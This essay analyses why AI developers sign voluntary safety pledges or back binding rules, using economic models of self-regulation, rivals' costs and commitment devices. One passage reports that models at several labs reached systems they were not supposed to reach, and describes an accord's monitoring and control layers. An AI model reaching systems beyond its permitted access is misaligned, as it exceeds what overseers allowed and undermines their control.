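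A company might join a self-regulation program because it is struggling to cut pollution, or because it already plans to, and either would distort a comparison of members with non-members. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Strict local rules in New Jersey, for example, might make membership cheaper for the whole of Dow Chemical without directly changing what Dow does in Louisiana. Their data covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants did not reduce their pollution intensity compared with equivalent plants, and in several versions of the analysis members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9% relative to non-members'. The average plant was cutting that figure by about 6% a year, so the estimated effect of joining was roughly the size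 of one year's reduction.

These findings are compatible with those of Maxwell and colleagues. Companies cleaned up when they felt threatened, but a joint pledge without checks or penalties led to no extra cleanup and may have reduced the pressure on its members. King and Lenox describe such a pledge as a potential "smoke screen" because it makes good and bad companies look alike. They contrast it with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which one scholar found worked well with the backing of a federal regulator that could inspect plants and shut them down.

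A company that markets itself as safe has a particular reason to dislike the smoke screen, because customers and recruits have more trouble telling which AI developers are careful if all of them have signed the same promise. Such a company should prefer rules under which somebody verifies compliance, and its reasons could be commercial as well as concern for safety.

### What AI companies have signed

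Four voluntary arrangements allow a comparison of the main developers.

| Developer | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
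| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Signed one chapter of three | Signed |

The 2023 commitments covered eight subjects, including testing before release, protection of model weights and research on social risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. Neither arrangement included penalties, and companies of every type signed, so one can infer little about a company from its signature.

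The EU code is more revealing because it is connected to a law. Signing is optional, but it gives a developer a recognized way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. A company that refuses still has those duties and must show compliance another way. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security but rejected those on transparency and copyright, which it said would harm innovation.

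Meta has signed the three arrangements that carry no legal consequences and refused the one that does. It seems to prefer promises to law, though its open-weight releases also give it a practical reason to object. xAI's choice is harder to explain, because a commercial-first company that wanted only to avoid safety rules is unlikely to have chosen the safety chapter.

### Do the companies keep their promises?

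Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met.

| Company | Overall score | Score on protecting model weights |
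|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% (highest) | Above zero |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | At least 60% | Above zero |
| Meta | At least 60% | 0% |
| Apple | 13% (lowest) | 0% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 17% |

Nvidia, IBM, Adobe, Palantir and five other signatories also scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues note that some of these companies largely do not develop models, so the commitment was a poor fit for them.

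OpenAI, not Anthropic, scored highest. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, and companies that signed early generally did better than those that signed late. Company type therefore explains less about these scores than about positions on state bills. A diversified company such as Google or Amazon can do well on voluntary commitments, and so can a mass-market lab that opposes legislation.

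The scores measure disclosure, though, and the companies had promised to publish information on only some of the subjects. A company with excellent security that says nothing about it gets zero. A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, because the researchers had no comparison group like the chemical companies outside Responsible Care, and the best performers may have been doing most of these things already. The White House had set up no way to monitor the 2023 promises, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise and that companies report publicly on how they have met them.

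### The White House Accord of 2026

By 2026 the threat of regulation had grown, and so had the number of voluntary arrangements. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department center examine new models for national security risks before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). In August, the administration's meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. A private rulebook can give large companies an advantage that a statute would not, because everyone can read a statute.

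Then came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it sets out for companies training frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
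2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), but did not say who would sit on it.

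The timing closely fits the model of Maxwell and colleagues. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems they were not supposed to reach. In a September poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. Companies facing that much anger should be willing to offer more than they did in 2023, and these companies offered more. The outside auditor is an improvement on Responsible Care, which had no such check in its first decade. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the accord sets no legal penalty for ignoring the findings. The chemical industry's experience suggests that the audits will be too weak unless someone outside the company can see the results and act on them.

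The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A company that had signed to avoid a law would hope for a reaction like Sacks's. Two months later, Amodei cited the accord in support of embedded evaluators, which he wants a federal law to require, and said Anthropic had begun working with them.

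### Can safety research itself weaken regulation?

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) extend the suspicion about pledges to technology. They use a framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who observed in 2003 that programmers can use code to reduce the burdens that law places on them. Yew and Judge see two ways to do this.

One reason firms prefer self-regulation is to avoid existing rules. Encryption, for instance, protects privacy, but a company can argue that encrypted data is no longer personal data, so privacy law does not apply to it. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertising with purchases in shops. They told the public that the technique protected personal information, while Google learned more about what its users bought.

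The other is to influence rules that legislators have not yet written, and here Yew and Judge turn to AI safety. They discuss three practices:

- Open release of models. Companies describe it as good for innovation and then ask for exemptions. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act contains an exemption, with exceptions.
- Evaluations, the tests that measure whether a model has dangerous abilities. Companies present them as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety frameworks, but also as too new to write into law. More research then makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific, while legislation continues to wait.
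- Automated alignment, in which one AI system supervises the training of another. Yew and Judge think this draws attention away from the human workers involved and makes it harder to decide who is liable when something goes wrong.

The argument about evaluations applies to Anthropic. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023. Yew and Judge also quote Anthropic's assurance that its first safety framework would not change current uses of its model Claude or make its products less available. They argue that safety institutes can add to the effect when they test models but keep the results secret, as Britain's often does, because the public then learns that the models were tested but not what the tests found.

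Yew and Judge argue that a technique can make AI safer and still help a company resist regulation. This is persuasive as a warning to legislators, but it doesn't establish motive, and most of their evidence is what companies said to governments rather than laws that changed as a result. The two claims about evaluations can also be consistent, because a test can be good enough for a company that can revise its policy next month but a poor thing to fix in a statute for ten years.

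If a company were citing immature science only as an excuse to avoid regulation, we would expect it to keep doing so as the science improved. Anthropic instead endorsed SB 53 the year after Amodei's letter, and in 2026 he asked for government tests that could stop a release. Altman and Hassabis have also come to favor outside testing before release, so by late 2026 the view that it was too early to regulate was less typical of the leading labs than it had been two years before.

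### Substitute for law, or first draft of it?

Voluntary practice can also make legislation easier, because legislators seldom know enough about a new technology to invent rules for it and can copy what careful companies already do. SB 53 legally requires safety frameworks, which developers had been publishing voluntarily. Companies likewise intended to follow their 2023 commitments only until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

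The drawback of copying voluntary practice into law is that companies in effect choose how strict the law is, and SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own. Such a law is still worth having, even if it requires nothing new when it passes, because a company can't quietly abandon a statute as it can a promise.

A company's response to a bill that would make its voluntary practices compulsory is the best evidence of what it wants from self-regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, OpenAI opposed it, and Google and Microsoft did not endorse it. In 2025, then, Anthropic treated its voluntary framework as a starting point for legislation, while OpenAI treated its own more as a substitute. Google's opposition to SB 1047 and support for preemption suggest that its position was closer to OpenAI's. Microsoft's silence on one bill is not enough evidence to determine its preference.

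Meta, which refused to sign the EU code and dislikes pacing, is the clearest example of a company that prefers self-regulation to law. Nvidia probably has the same preference. Huang signed the accord, which mainly concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, but dissented when Amodei proposed slowing those companies down. xAI has not consistently favored either approach.

OpenAI and Google have since moved toward supporting outside oversight. Hassabis's plan for voluntary reviews that could later become compulsory is almost by definition an early version of regulation. Altman now supports outside testing, but neither company has yet faced a bill that would turn its executive's proposal into law.

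Anthropic explains its voluntary action as part of what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. If this works as well as he thinks, it partly addresses free riding, because careless companies lose staff. It would also weaken the case for a law, but he still asks for one because he says there is also a commercial race to the bottom.

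Anthropic's political spending is even harder to reconcile with a wish to prevent regulation. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, companies are safe from a law as long as organizing for it remains expensive. By donating to the Public First network, Anthropic has paid part of that expense for supporters of regulation. A company would not do this if it hoped that voluntary promises would be enough to prevent a law. It might do so because it was concerned about the risks or expected to profit from the law.

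## How can a company profit from a rule that raises its own costs?

A company can profit from an expensive rule if the rule costs its competitors more. Competitors with higher costs sell less or charge more, which lets the company take some of their customers or raise its own price. If the company gains more this way than it spends on compliance, it has a commercial reason to lobby for the rule, whether or not the rule protects anyone. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs."

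### Why raising rivals' costs can pay

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Predatory pricing is risky because the large firm loses money immediately, and faster than its smaller rival, and recovers it only if the rival leaves the market. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable from the start, because a firm with higher costs soon cuts its output, and it can be profitable even if the rival never leaves. It can also be cheap, since a mandatory product standard, for example, may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

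The strategy can work even when the dominant firm's own costs rise substantially. Salop and Scheffman cite an American case in which an industry-wide wage contract raised everyone's costs. It hurt the small firms most because they relied more on labor than the dominant firms, which used more machinery.

Their test for whether the strategy is profitable assumes one dominant firm and many small ones. The small firms sell as much as they profitably can at the going price, and the dominant firm serves the remaining customers. When a rule raises the small firms' costs, they sell less, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same quantity. It gains if its price rises by more than its average cost does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule adds $1 to the small firms' cost per unit and lets the dominant firm charge 60 cents more. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than 60 cents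 to its own average cost.

How far the price rises depends on the customers. If they have few alternatives, they pay most of the extra cost. If they would stop buying at the slightest increase, the price can't rise and the dominant firm gains nothing from its rivals' higher costs. The strategy usually hurts customers, but Salop and Scheffman allow for an exception when a rule makes the product more attractive. A safety rule could do that, and customers might then be better off even at a higher price.

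### How much better prepared must the company be?

Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, built a model of two competing firms to explain why some companies lobby for climate regulation. It has three stages:

1. Each firm offers a policymaker political contributions, which vary with how strict a rule the policymaker chooses.
2. The policymaker weighs the money against their own view of good policy and sets a rule of strength *r*. The rule adds *r*/*F* to a firm's cost of making one unit, where *F* measures how well prepared the firm is.
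3. The firms decide how much to produce. The price is α minus their combined output, so a larger α means a more valuable market.

Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. Its profit is then

(α + *r*γ)² / 9, where γ = 1/*F*(rival) − 2/*F*(own).

A stricter rule raises a firm's profit only if the firm is more than twice as well prepared as its rival, meaning that the rule raises the rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own. In this market, the price rises by a third of the two firms' combined increase in unit cost. If a firm's own unit cost rises by 1, the price has to rise by more than 1 for its profit to grow, so the combined increase has to be more than 3 and the rival's increase more than 2.

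The table works this out for α = 12, *r* = 2 and a rival with *F* = 1.

| Firm's own preparedness | Added to its unit cost | Price | Its profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| *F* = 1.5 | 1.33 | 5.11 | 14.3 | 9.7 |
| *F* = 2 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| *F* = 4 | 0.50 | 4.83 | 18.8 | 8.0 |

At *F* = 4, the rule adds 0.50 to the firm's unit cost but raises the price by 0.83. The firm earns more on each unit and sells more units, so it supports the rule. At *F* = 1.5, the firm is still better prepared than its rival, but its profit falls from 16 to about 14.3. It therefore opposes the rule, even though the rival loses almost four times as much profit.

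Critics of safety-branded companies such as Anthropic often argue that a rule would burden competitors more than the company itself. In Kennard's model, that isn't enough to make the company want the rule, as in the *F* = 1.5 case. The company must also win enough business, or raise its price enough, to cover its own compliance costs.

The model also suggests that firms with a commercial interest in regulation will often be politically weak. At *F* = 4, the supporter gains 2.8 while its rival loses 8.0, so the rival has more reason to spend money to influence the outcome. Kennard shows that the supporter's contributions shrink to nothing as a policymaker's own interest in regulating does, while the opponent still has to pay to block the rule. Help for the weaker firm makes regulation cheaper for the industry, but it also narrows the leader's advantage, and in some cases the leader's support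 falls so much that the final rule is weaker.

### What companies did when Congress considered a carbon market

Kennard tested the theory on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as the Waxman-Markey bill. It would have created a cap-and-trade system, which limits total carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate.

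The data covered 8,216 publicly traded American companies in 276 industries. Kennard counted a company as a supporter if it reported lobbying on the bill and also backed it in public. Nobody could observe what the bill would cost each company, so Kennard used coal as a proxy, since companies in places that depend on coal could expect larger increases in energy costs. Kennard measured the share of a company's industry rivals in zip codes where power plants used more coal than the median and, separately, the share in zip codes with coal reserves.

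Companies whose rivals faced high costs were more likely to support the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure was associated with about a 70% higher chance of supportive lobbying, up from a base rate of 0.8% to roughly 1.4%. Very few companies lobbied for the bill, even among those with the most to gain from it, but the supplement to *The Enemy of My Enemy* estimates that at least about 35% of the companies lobbying on the bill were in favor.

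The result is a correlation, and Kennard urges caution. Missing data reduced the two main analyses to 531 and about 2,700 companies. Kennard located companies by their headquarters, which can be far from their factories. In a check of 100 companies, about 15% produced nothing near their headquarters, but the pattern held when the analysis used states instead of zip codes. It also held after Kennard adjusted for the free permits that some industries were due to receive, which would have given them another reason to support the bill.

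A company's own exposure to coal had no statistically significant effect, which is a harder problem for the model. Kennard calls this result surprising and takes it as a sign that relative costs matter more than absolute ones. But the model's formula gives a firm's own cost twice the weight of its rival's. The test therefore supports the general claim that companies consider their rivals' costs, and gives much less support to the exact condition that a firm must be twice as well prepared as its rival.

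Kennard's clearest individual case is Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider. In 2004, voters approved a requirement to use more renewable energy, which Xcel and other utilities had opposed. Xcel then found that it could comply easily, while its biggest competitors, which ran older and less efficient natural gas plants, struggled. It gained market share, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement. Xcel changed its position after learning that it profited from the rule, which is good evidence that its support was strategic.

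Alcoa, an aluminum producer, is a less convincing case. It was among the most vocal supporters of the 2009 bill and a founding member of the business coalition whose draft the bill followed. Nearly 70% of its smelting ran on hydroelectric power under long-term contracts. Its competitor Noranda had a single smelter in Missouri, powered by a utility that burned almost nothing but coal, and threatened to move to Mexico if the bill passed. Alcoa was clearly better prepared, but the London Metal Exchange sets a world price for aluminum, and Kennard notes that producers can't pass their costs on to customers. Noranda's trouble would therefore barely affect the price Alcoa received, and Salop and Scheffman expect no gain from raising rivals' costs in that situation. Alcoa may have had another reason to support the bill, such as its special provisions for energy-intensive industries that compete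 with imports.

The bill's failure fits Kennard's prediction that opponents have more at stake. Meng and Rode (2019), in *Data from: The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. They identified winners and losers by whether a company's stock rose or fell when the bill's odds improved in a prediction market, according to emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports that the expected winners outspent the losers but had less influence, and the chance of passage fell from 55% to 42%. A company that expects to profit from a law may therefore spend heavily on it and still lose, so a bill's defeat is little evidence of whether its corporate supporters meant what they said.

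### Voluntary safety work as the first step in a campaign

Companies sometimes go beyond what the law requires and then ask for a stricter law. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) explains how both can be part of one plan. The government in the model wants to do what is best for society, but it doesn't know how much a cleaner technology costs. It would require the technology if it were cheap, but at first it suspects the technology is expensive. The two firms know the true cost, and one can use the technology more cheaply than the other.

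Denicolò gives a numerical example. Scaled so that each firm earns 100 per period when there is no rule, it works like this:

1. The more efficient firm adopts the cleaner technology voluntarily. If the technology is cheap, this costs the firm nothing in the example. If it is expensive, the firm's profit drops to 56, because its rival goes on using the dirty technology.
2. The government sees this, concludes that the technology is probably cheap, and requires everyone to use it.
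3. The efficient firm now earns 156 if the technology is cheap and 127 if it is expensive. Its rival earns only 25 or 14.

The efficient firm gains from the rule in both cases, so the government learns nothing if the firm merely announces that compliance is cheap. Adopting the technology is more convincing, because a firm that finds it expensive gives up 44 before the rule to gain 27 after it. Bluffing this way is profitable only if the period after the rule counts for more than about 1.65 times the period before it, for instance because it lasts longer. In that case, the government can't fully trust adoption as a sign of low costs, and it may impose a rule that does more harm than good.

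An AI developer could follow the same plan. It could build a testing team, publish a safety framework and hire outside evaluators before any law requires them. It could then show legislators that the work is affordable and offer its own practices as a draft of the law. In Denicolò's model, this voluntary spending is an investment. It signals that compliance is affordable, and the company benefits when the new law makes its competitors spend too. A company with purely commercial motives could therefore have good reason to spend on safety, so the spending is weak evidence of sincerity when the company is also lobbying to make its competitors spend the same.

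The company in Denicolò's model welcomes the law and may lobby for it, whereas companies in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model restrain themselves to prevent one. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which it said would formalize what it already did, fits Denicolò's model better. But a company that sincerely wanted the whole industry to be careful would also adopt safety practices before asking for a law.

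The oil company Arco may have used this strategy in California. It developed a cleaner gasoline called EC-X in the 1980s and later asked the state's air regulator to base its 1996 standards on that fuel. The new rules would make refining more expensive, and the industry's trade association strongly opposed them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. The industry became more concentrated afterward. Denicolò also mentions DuPont, which held patents on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons and broke with other producers to lobby for tighter limits on those chemicals.

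Denicolò calls the conditions for this strategy restrictive, and AI companies meet them only in part. The government has to be reluctant to regulate because it thinks compliance is too expensive. California's legislature had already passed the stricter SB 1047, so it didn't need to be shown that compliance was affordable, though the governor who vetoed that bill might have. In the model, a firm that would lose from a rule never does the voluntary work, since it has nothing to gain by encouraging regulation. Yet OpenAI and Google did such work without supporting SB 53, perhaps hoping to prevent a law.

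### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company rarely wins a law by telling legislators that the law will hurt its competitors. It needs a public reason, and other people may sincerely supply one. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes this kind of alliance using the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors one day a week.

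Yandle had joined the government expecting to teach regulators economics, because so many rules achieved their goals at needlessly high cost. He found that many regulators already knew the economics, and that companies sometimes worried he would get an expensive rule abolished. He concluded that a rule's expense often made it valuable to somebody.

*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) argues that lasting regulation of this kind needs both Baptists and bootleggers, because moral appeals and campaign money each fail alone. The Baptists make the law respectable and monitor its enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. The bootleggers use some of their expected profits to help the law through the legislature. They also care more about its details. Baptists might have favored a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would have opposed it because it would have taken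 away their customers as well as their competitors.

Yandle's best example from industry concerns the northern spotted owl. In the early 1990s, court decisions and federal rules protected the bird's habitat in the forests of the Pacific Northwest. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the rules also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, and lumber prices rose sharply. Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81% more than a year earlier. It made more money despite the cost of the restrictions because other suppliers lost far more timber. Environmentalists were just as pleased with the rules, for reasons unrelated to Weyerhaeuser's profits.

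In AI policy, the Baptists would be the researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be companies that expect a law to handicap their competitors. A company that markets itself on safety could be both. Yandle allows for bootleggers who pose as Baptists, such as the corn growers who defended their ethanol subsidy in 1998 by pointing to global warming. He says less about people who believe in the cause and also profit from it. If Anthropic's leaders fear advanced AI and would also gain from regulating it, it isn't useful to ask which group they belong to.

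The theory also doesn't show that a rule is bad. Protecting the owls may have been worth the higher price of lumber, whatever Weyerhaeuser earned from it. Yandle's account is more useful for spotting where commercial motives are likely to appear in a bill. His warning signs include requirements to use a particular technology, stricter standards for newcomers than for established firms, and exemptions for existing facilities. An AI bill that prescribed one company's own testing method would deserve more suspicion than a bill that set a safety goal and let each developer choose how to meet it.

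### How well the models fit AI

These models are mostly about factories, fuel and electricity, and AI differs from those industries in ways that affect how easily a company could profit from regulation.

In Kennard's model, a rule adds to the cost of every unit. Some AI safety measures do this, such as checking each user's request for signs of misuse. But testing a new AI model, publishing a report on it or hiring an auditor costs about the same however many users the model has. These fixed costs don't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so they give competitors no direct reason to raise prices or sell less.

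A company can profit from higher fixed costs only if they drive a competitor out or keep a new one from entering. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that this can work even if the company's own costs rise by as much as everyone else's. If each firm in a market like the one in the table has fixed costs of 6 and no per-unit costs, three firms can survive, and each earns 9 before fixed costs and 3 after them. If a rule then adds 4 to each firm's fixed costs, three firms would each lose 1, so one leaves. The remaining two each earn 16 before fixed costs and 6 after them, twice what they earned without the rule. One of them would still earn more than it did without the rule if the rule had cost it 6 instead of 4.

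A rule that adds a fixed cost helps a company only if the cost is high enough to drive out a competitor. If the rule had added only 2, all three firms would have stayed and each would have earned 1 instead of 3. A light paperwork requirement therefore slightly lowers every firm's profit, while a heavy one can raise the profits of the firms that remain. Hviid and Olczak also find that the company behind the rule can be less efficient than the rival it drives out, so it need not be better prepared than its competitors to benefit. A rule that exempts small developers can't drive them out this way, though it could still drive out a weaker large developer.

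A rule that adds to unit costs is easier to profit from when there are more than two firms, and several companies develop frontier models. Kennard's supplement extends the model to any number of firms, *N*. A firm gains if the rule raises its unit cost by less than (*N* − 1)/*N* of the average increase for its rivals. That threshold is one-half with two firms and five-sixths with six. A modest lead in safety could then be enough to profit, and more than one company could gain from the same rule. If the leading developers differ in how well prepared they are, this version of the theory predicts that several might support regulation for commercial reasons. That makes it harder to explain why Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53.

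It is harder for a company to profit from a rule when some of its competitors don't have to follow it. Kennard's model includes foreign firms that sell in the domestic market without obeying its rules, and these firms always gain when the rules get stricter. If two of the six firms in a market are foreign, a domestic firm gains only if the rule raises its unit cost by less than half the average increase for its domestic rivals. If three are foreign, the limit is one-third. AI companies do have such competitors, including Chinese developers, but a law can reduce the problem by covering every model sold in the country, wherever it was trained.

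Open-weight models are harder to bring under such a law, and they give customers an alternative when the price of a closed model rises. The more easily customers can switch, the closer an AI company is to Alcoa's position, where trouble for one competitor does little to raise the price. But a closed developer might gain from a law that domestic open-weight developers find hard to obey, and still lose customers to foreign models.

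Kennard's main model treats each firm's preparedness for the rule as fixed, but competitors can hire safety researchers and copy each other's methods. An extension in the supplement lets firms invest in catching up. If investment is cheap and costs both firms the same, the gap in preparedness closes completely, and neither firm has a commercial reason to want the rule. If one firm can always improve more cheaply, a gap remains. AI safety may be closer to the first case because developers publish many of their methods, although experienced staff are harder to acquire.

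The models also assume that competing products are identical, while AI companies compete largely on how capable their models are. A month's delay for testing might let rivals catch up with the leading company, or it might give that company another month of selling the best model available, so it isn't equivalent to a fixed increase in price. A slowdown that applied to every company could even benefit them all. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a formal model of AI development, finds that some rules leave both players better off because each can rely on the other to keep to its plan, though weak rules can make the technology less safe.

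Finally, a rule can outlast the advantage that made it attractive. Yandle gives the example of AT&T, which had a protected monopoly on American telephone service for decades. New technology then made neighboring businesses more promising than telephone service, but regulation barred AT&T from entering them. An AI company that asks for a permanent law takes a similar risk. It may have the best safety team when the law passes, but a few years later it could have more trouble obeying the law than any other company.

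## What reasons other than hurting rivals could a company have to want binding rules?

An AI company might want to spend more on safety but be unable to afford it while its competitors spend less. A law that binds all of them removes that problem, so a company could welcome it without wanting to hurt its rivals. Economists call this a commitment device, because it makes a promise believable by penalizing anyone who breaks it.

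### Rules as a commitment device

Suppose two labs each choose between being careful, which means testing thoroughly and delaying a release when the tests go badly, and being careless. The profits are invented:

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 3, B earns 10 |
| Lab A is careless | A earns 10, B earns 3 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

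Lab A earns 2 more by being careless, whatever Lab B does. Lab B faces the same choice, so both are careless and earn 5, although each would earn 8 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual promises don't solve it, because each lab gains by breaking its promise. A formal agreement between the companies might work, but companies that restrained themselves together would risk antitrust liability (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

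Now suppose a law fines a careless lab 3. If its competitor is careful, a lab earns 8 by being careful and 7 by being careless. If its competitor is careless, it earns 3 by being careful and 2 by being careless. Both labs therefore do better by being careful, so each earns 8, which is 3 more than without the law, and neither pays the fine.

The fine has to be more than 2 to work. A fine of 1 would leave both labs careless and earning 4, which is worse for them than having no law. If the regulator caught only half the violations, the fine would have to be more than 4. By this standard, SB 53 is a weak commitment device because its maximum penalty is tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. Any deterrent would have to come mostly from the embarrassment of breaking a published promise.

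In a real market, one lab may already be careful while the other is not, so the careful lab earns 3 and the careless lab earns 10. Under the law, both earn 8. The careful lab gains 5 and supports the law, while the careless lab loses 2 and opposes it. Both take these positions whatever they believe about the dangers of AI.

The table doesn't explain why the careful lab is careful in the first place, since it could earn 5 instead of 3 by becoming careless. Either it gets some benefit that the table leaves out, such as customers and recruits who like its reputation, or its leaders value safety for its own sake. The careless lab opposes the law because it assumes the careful lab will stay careful. If it expects the careful lab to become careless too, it should support the law, because it would earn 8 with the law and 5 without it.

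Anthropic made the commitment argument when it endorsed SB 53, warning that without the law labs "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Just before the law took effect, Anthropic added that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Anthropic was already doing most of what the bill required, so its position resembled that of the careful lab.

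The argument explains why Anthropic supported the law better than it explains why its competitors didn't. They had similar practices, so the law would have required little change from them and protected each of them if another relaxed its standards. They may have wanted to stay free to relax their own standards, or feared that California would follow a mild law with a strict one.

A law also commits only the labs it covers. If a foreign competitor can stay careless, a careful domestic lab earns 3 again. OpenAI and Google have both cited foreign competition. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri replies that leads in AI are too short to justify giving up safety for them, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen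 months. But a company could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figure, because even a short delay could let such a close competitor overtake it. Amodei's answer is to combine slower development with export controls and an attempt to coordinate with China.

### When developers would ask for regulation

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, develops a related argument formally. It concerns two companies that depend on each other instead of competing. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The game has four steps:

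1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.
3. The developer brings the model up to some level of safety. Its cost grows with the square of that level.
4. The specialist adds more safety, at a cost that grows with the square of the addition. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

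The table applies the paper's formulas to a simple case in which each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

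Without rules, each company contributes 0.25. When the law requires the specialist alone to reach 0.40, the developer can contribute nothing. The product ends up less safe than it would have been without a law, which Laufer and colleagues call backfiring. They prove that whenever both companies share the revenue, some minimum for the specialist alone will backfire. The harmful minimum is always below the level of safety the companies would have reached without a rule.

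Stronger rules for both companies double the product's safety in this example and raise each company's profit by a third. The companies couldn't get the same result from an informal agreement. If the developer did its half, the specialist would stop at 0.75, earning 0.31 and leaving the developer with about 0.13. The developer would foresee this and not invest. Laufer and colleagues conclude that companies in this position would prefer regulation and "even seek it out". They also solved 49,686 versions of the game in which companies choose performance as well as safety, and again found some rules that backfired and others that benefited everyone.

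Rules that bind only the specialist often help the developer, as in the second row. A frontier developer that cared only about profit might ask governments to regulate the uses of AI but not the AI models themselves. Anthropic has asked for rules that are less convenient for itself, since SB 53 and Amodei's federal proposals put the main duties on frontier developers. The economic model includes only one developer, so it can't show how competing developers would behave. It also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, and a developer whose customers don't care about safety would gain much less from such rules.

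### Shared accidents

An accident at one AI company can damage the others. Customers may stop trusting the technology, and legislators may punish the whole industry, as chemical companies feared after Bhopal. A company's own precautions only reduce its own chance of an accident, so it needs binding rules to reduce the chance of one elsewhere.

Suppose six developers each have a 2% chance per year of an accident that would cost every developer $10 billion. Each developer's expected loss is $1.2 billion a year. A developer that made itself perfectly safe would reduce its expected loss only to $1 billion, because the other five could still have accidents. A rule that halved the risk at all six would reduce it to $600 million, so the developer should be willing to pay more for the rule than for making itself perfectly safe.

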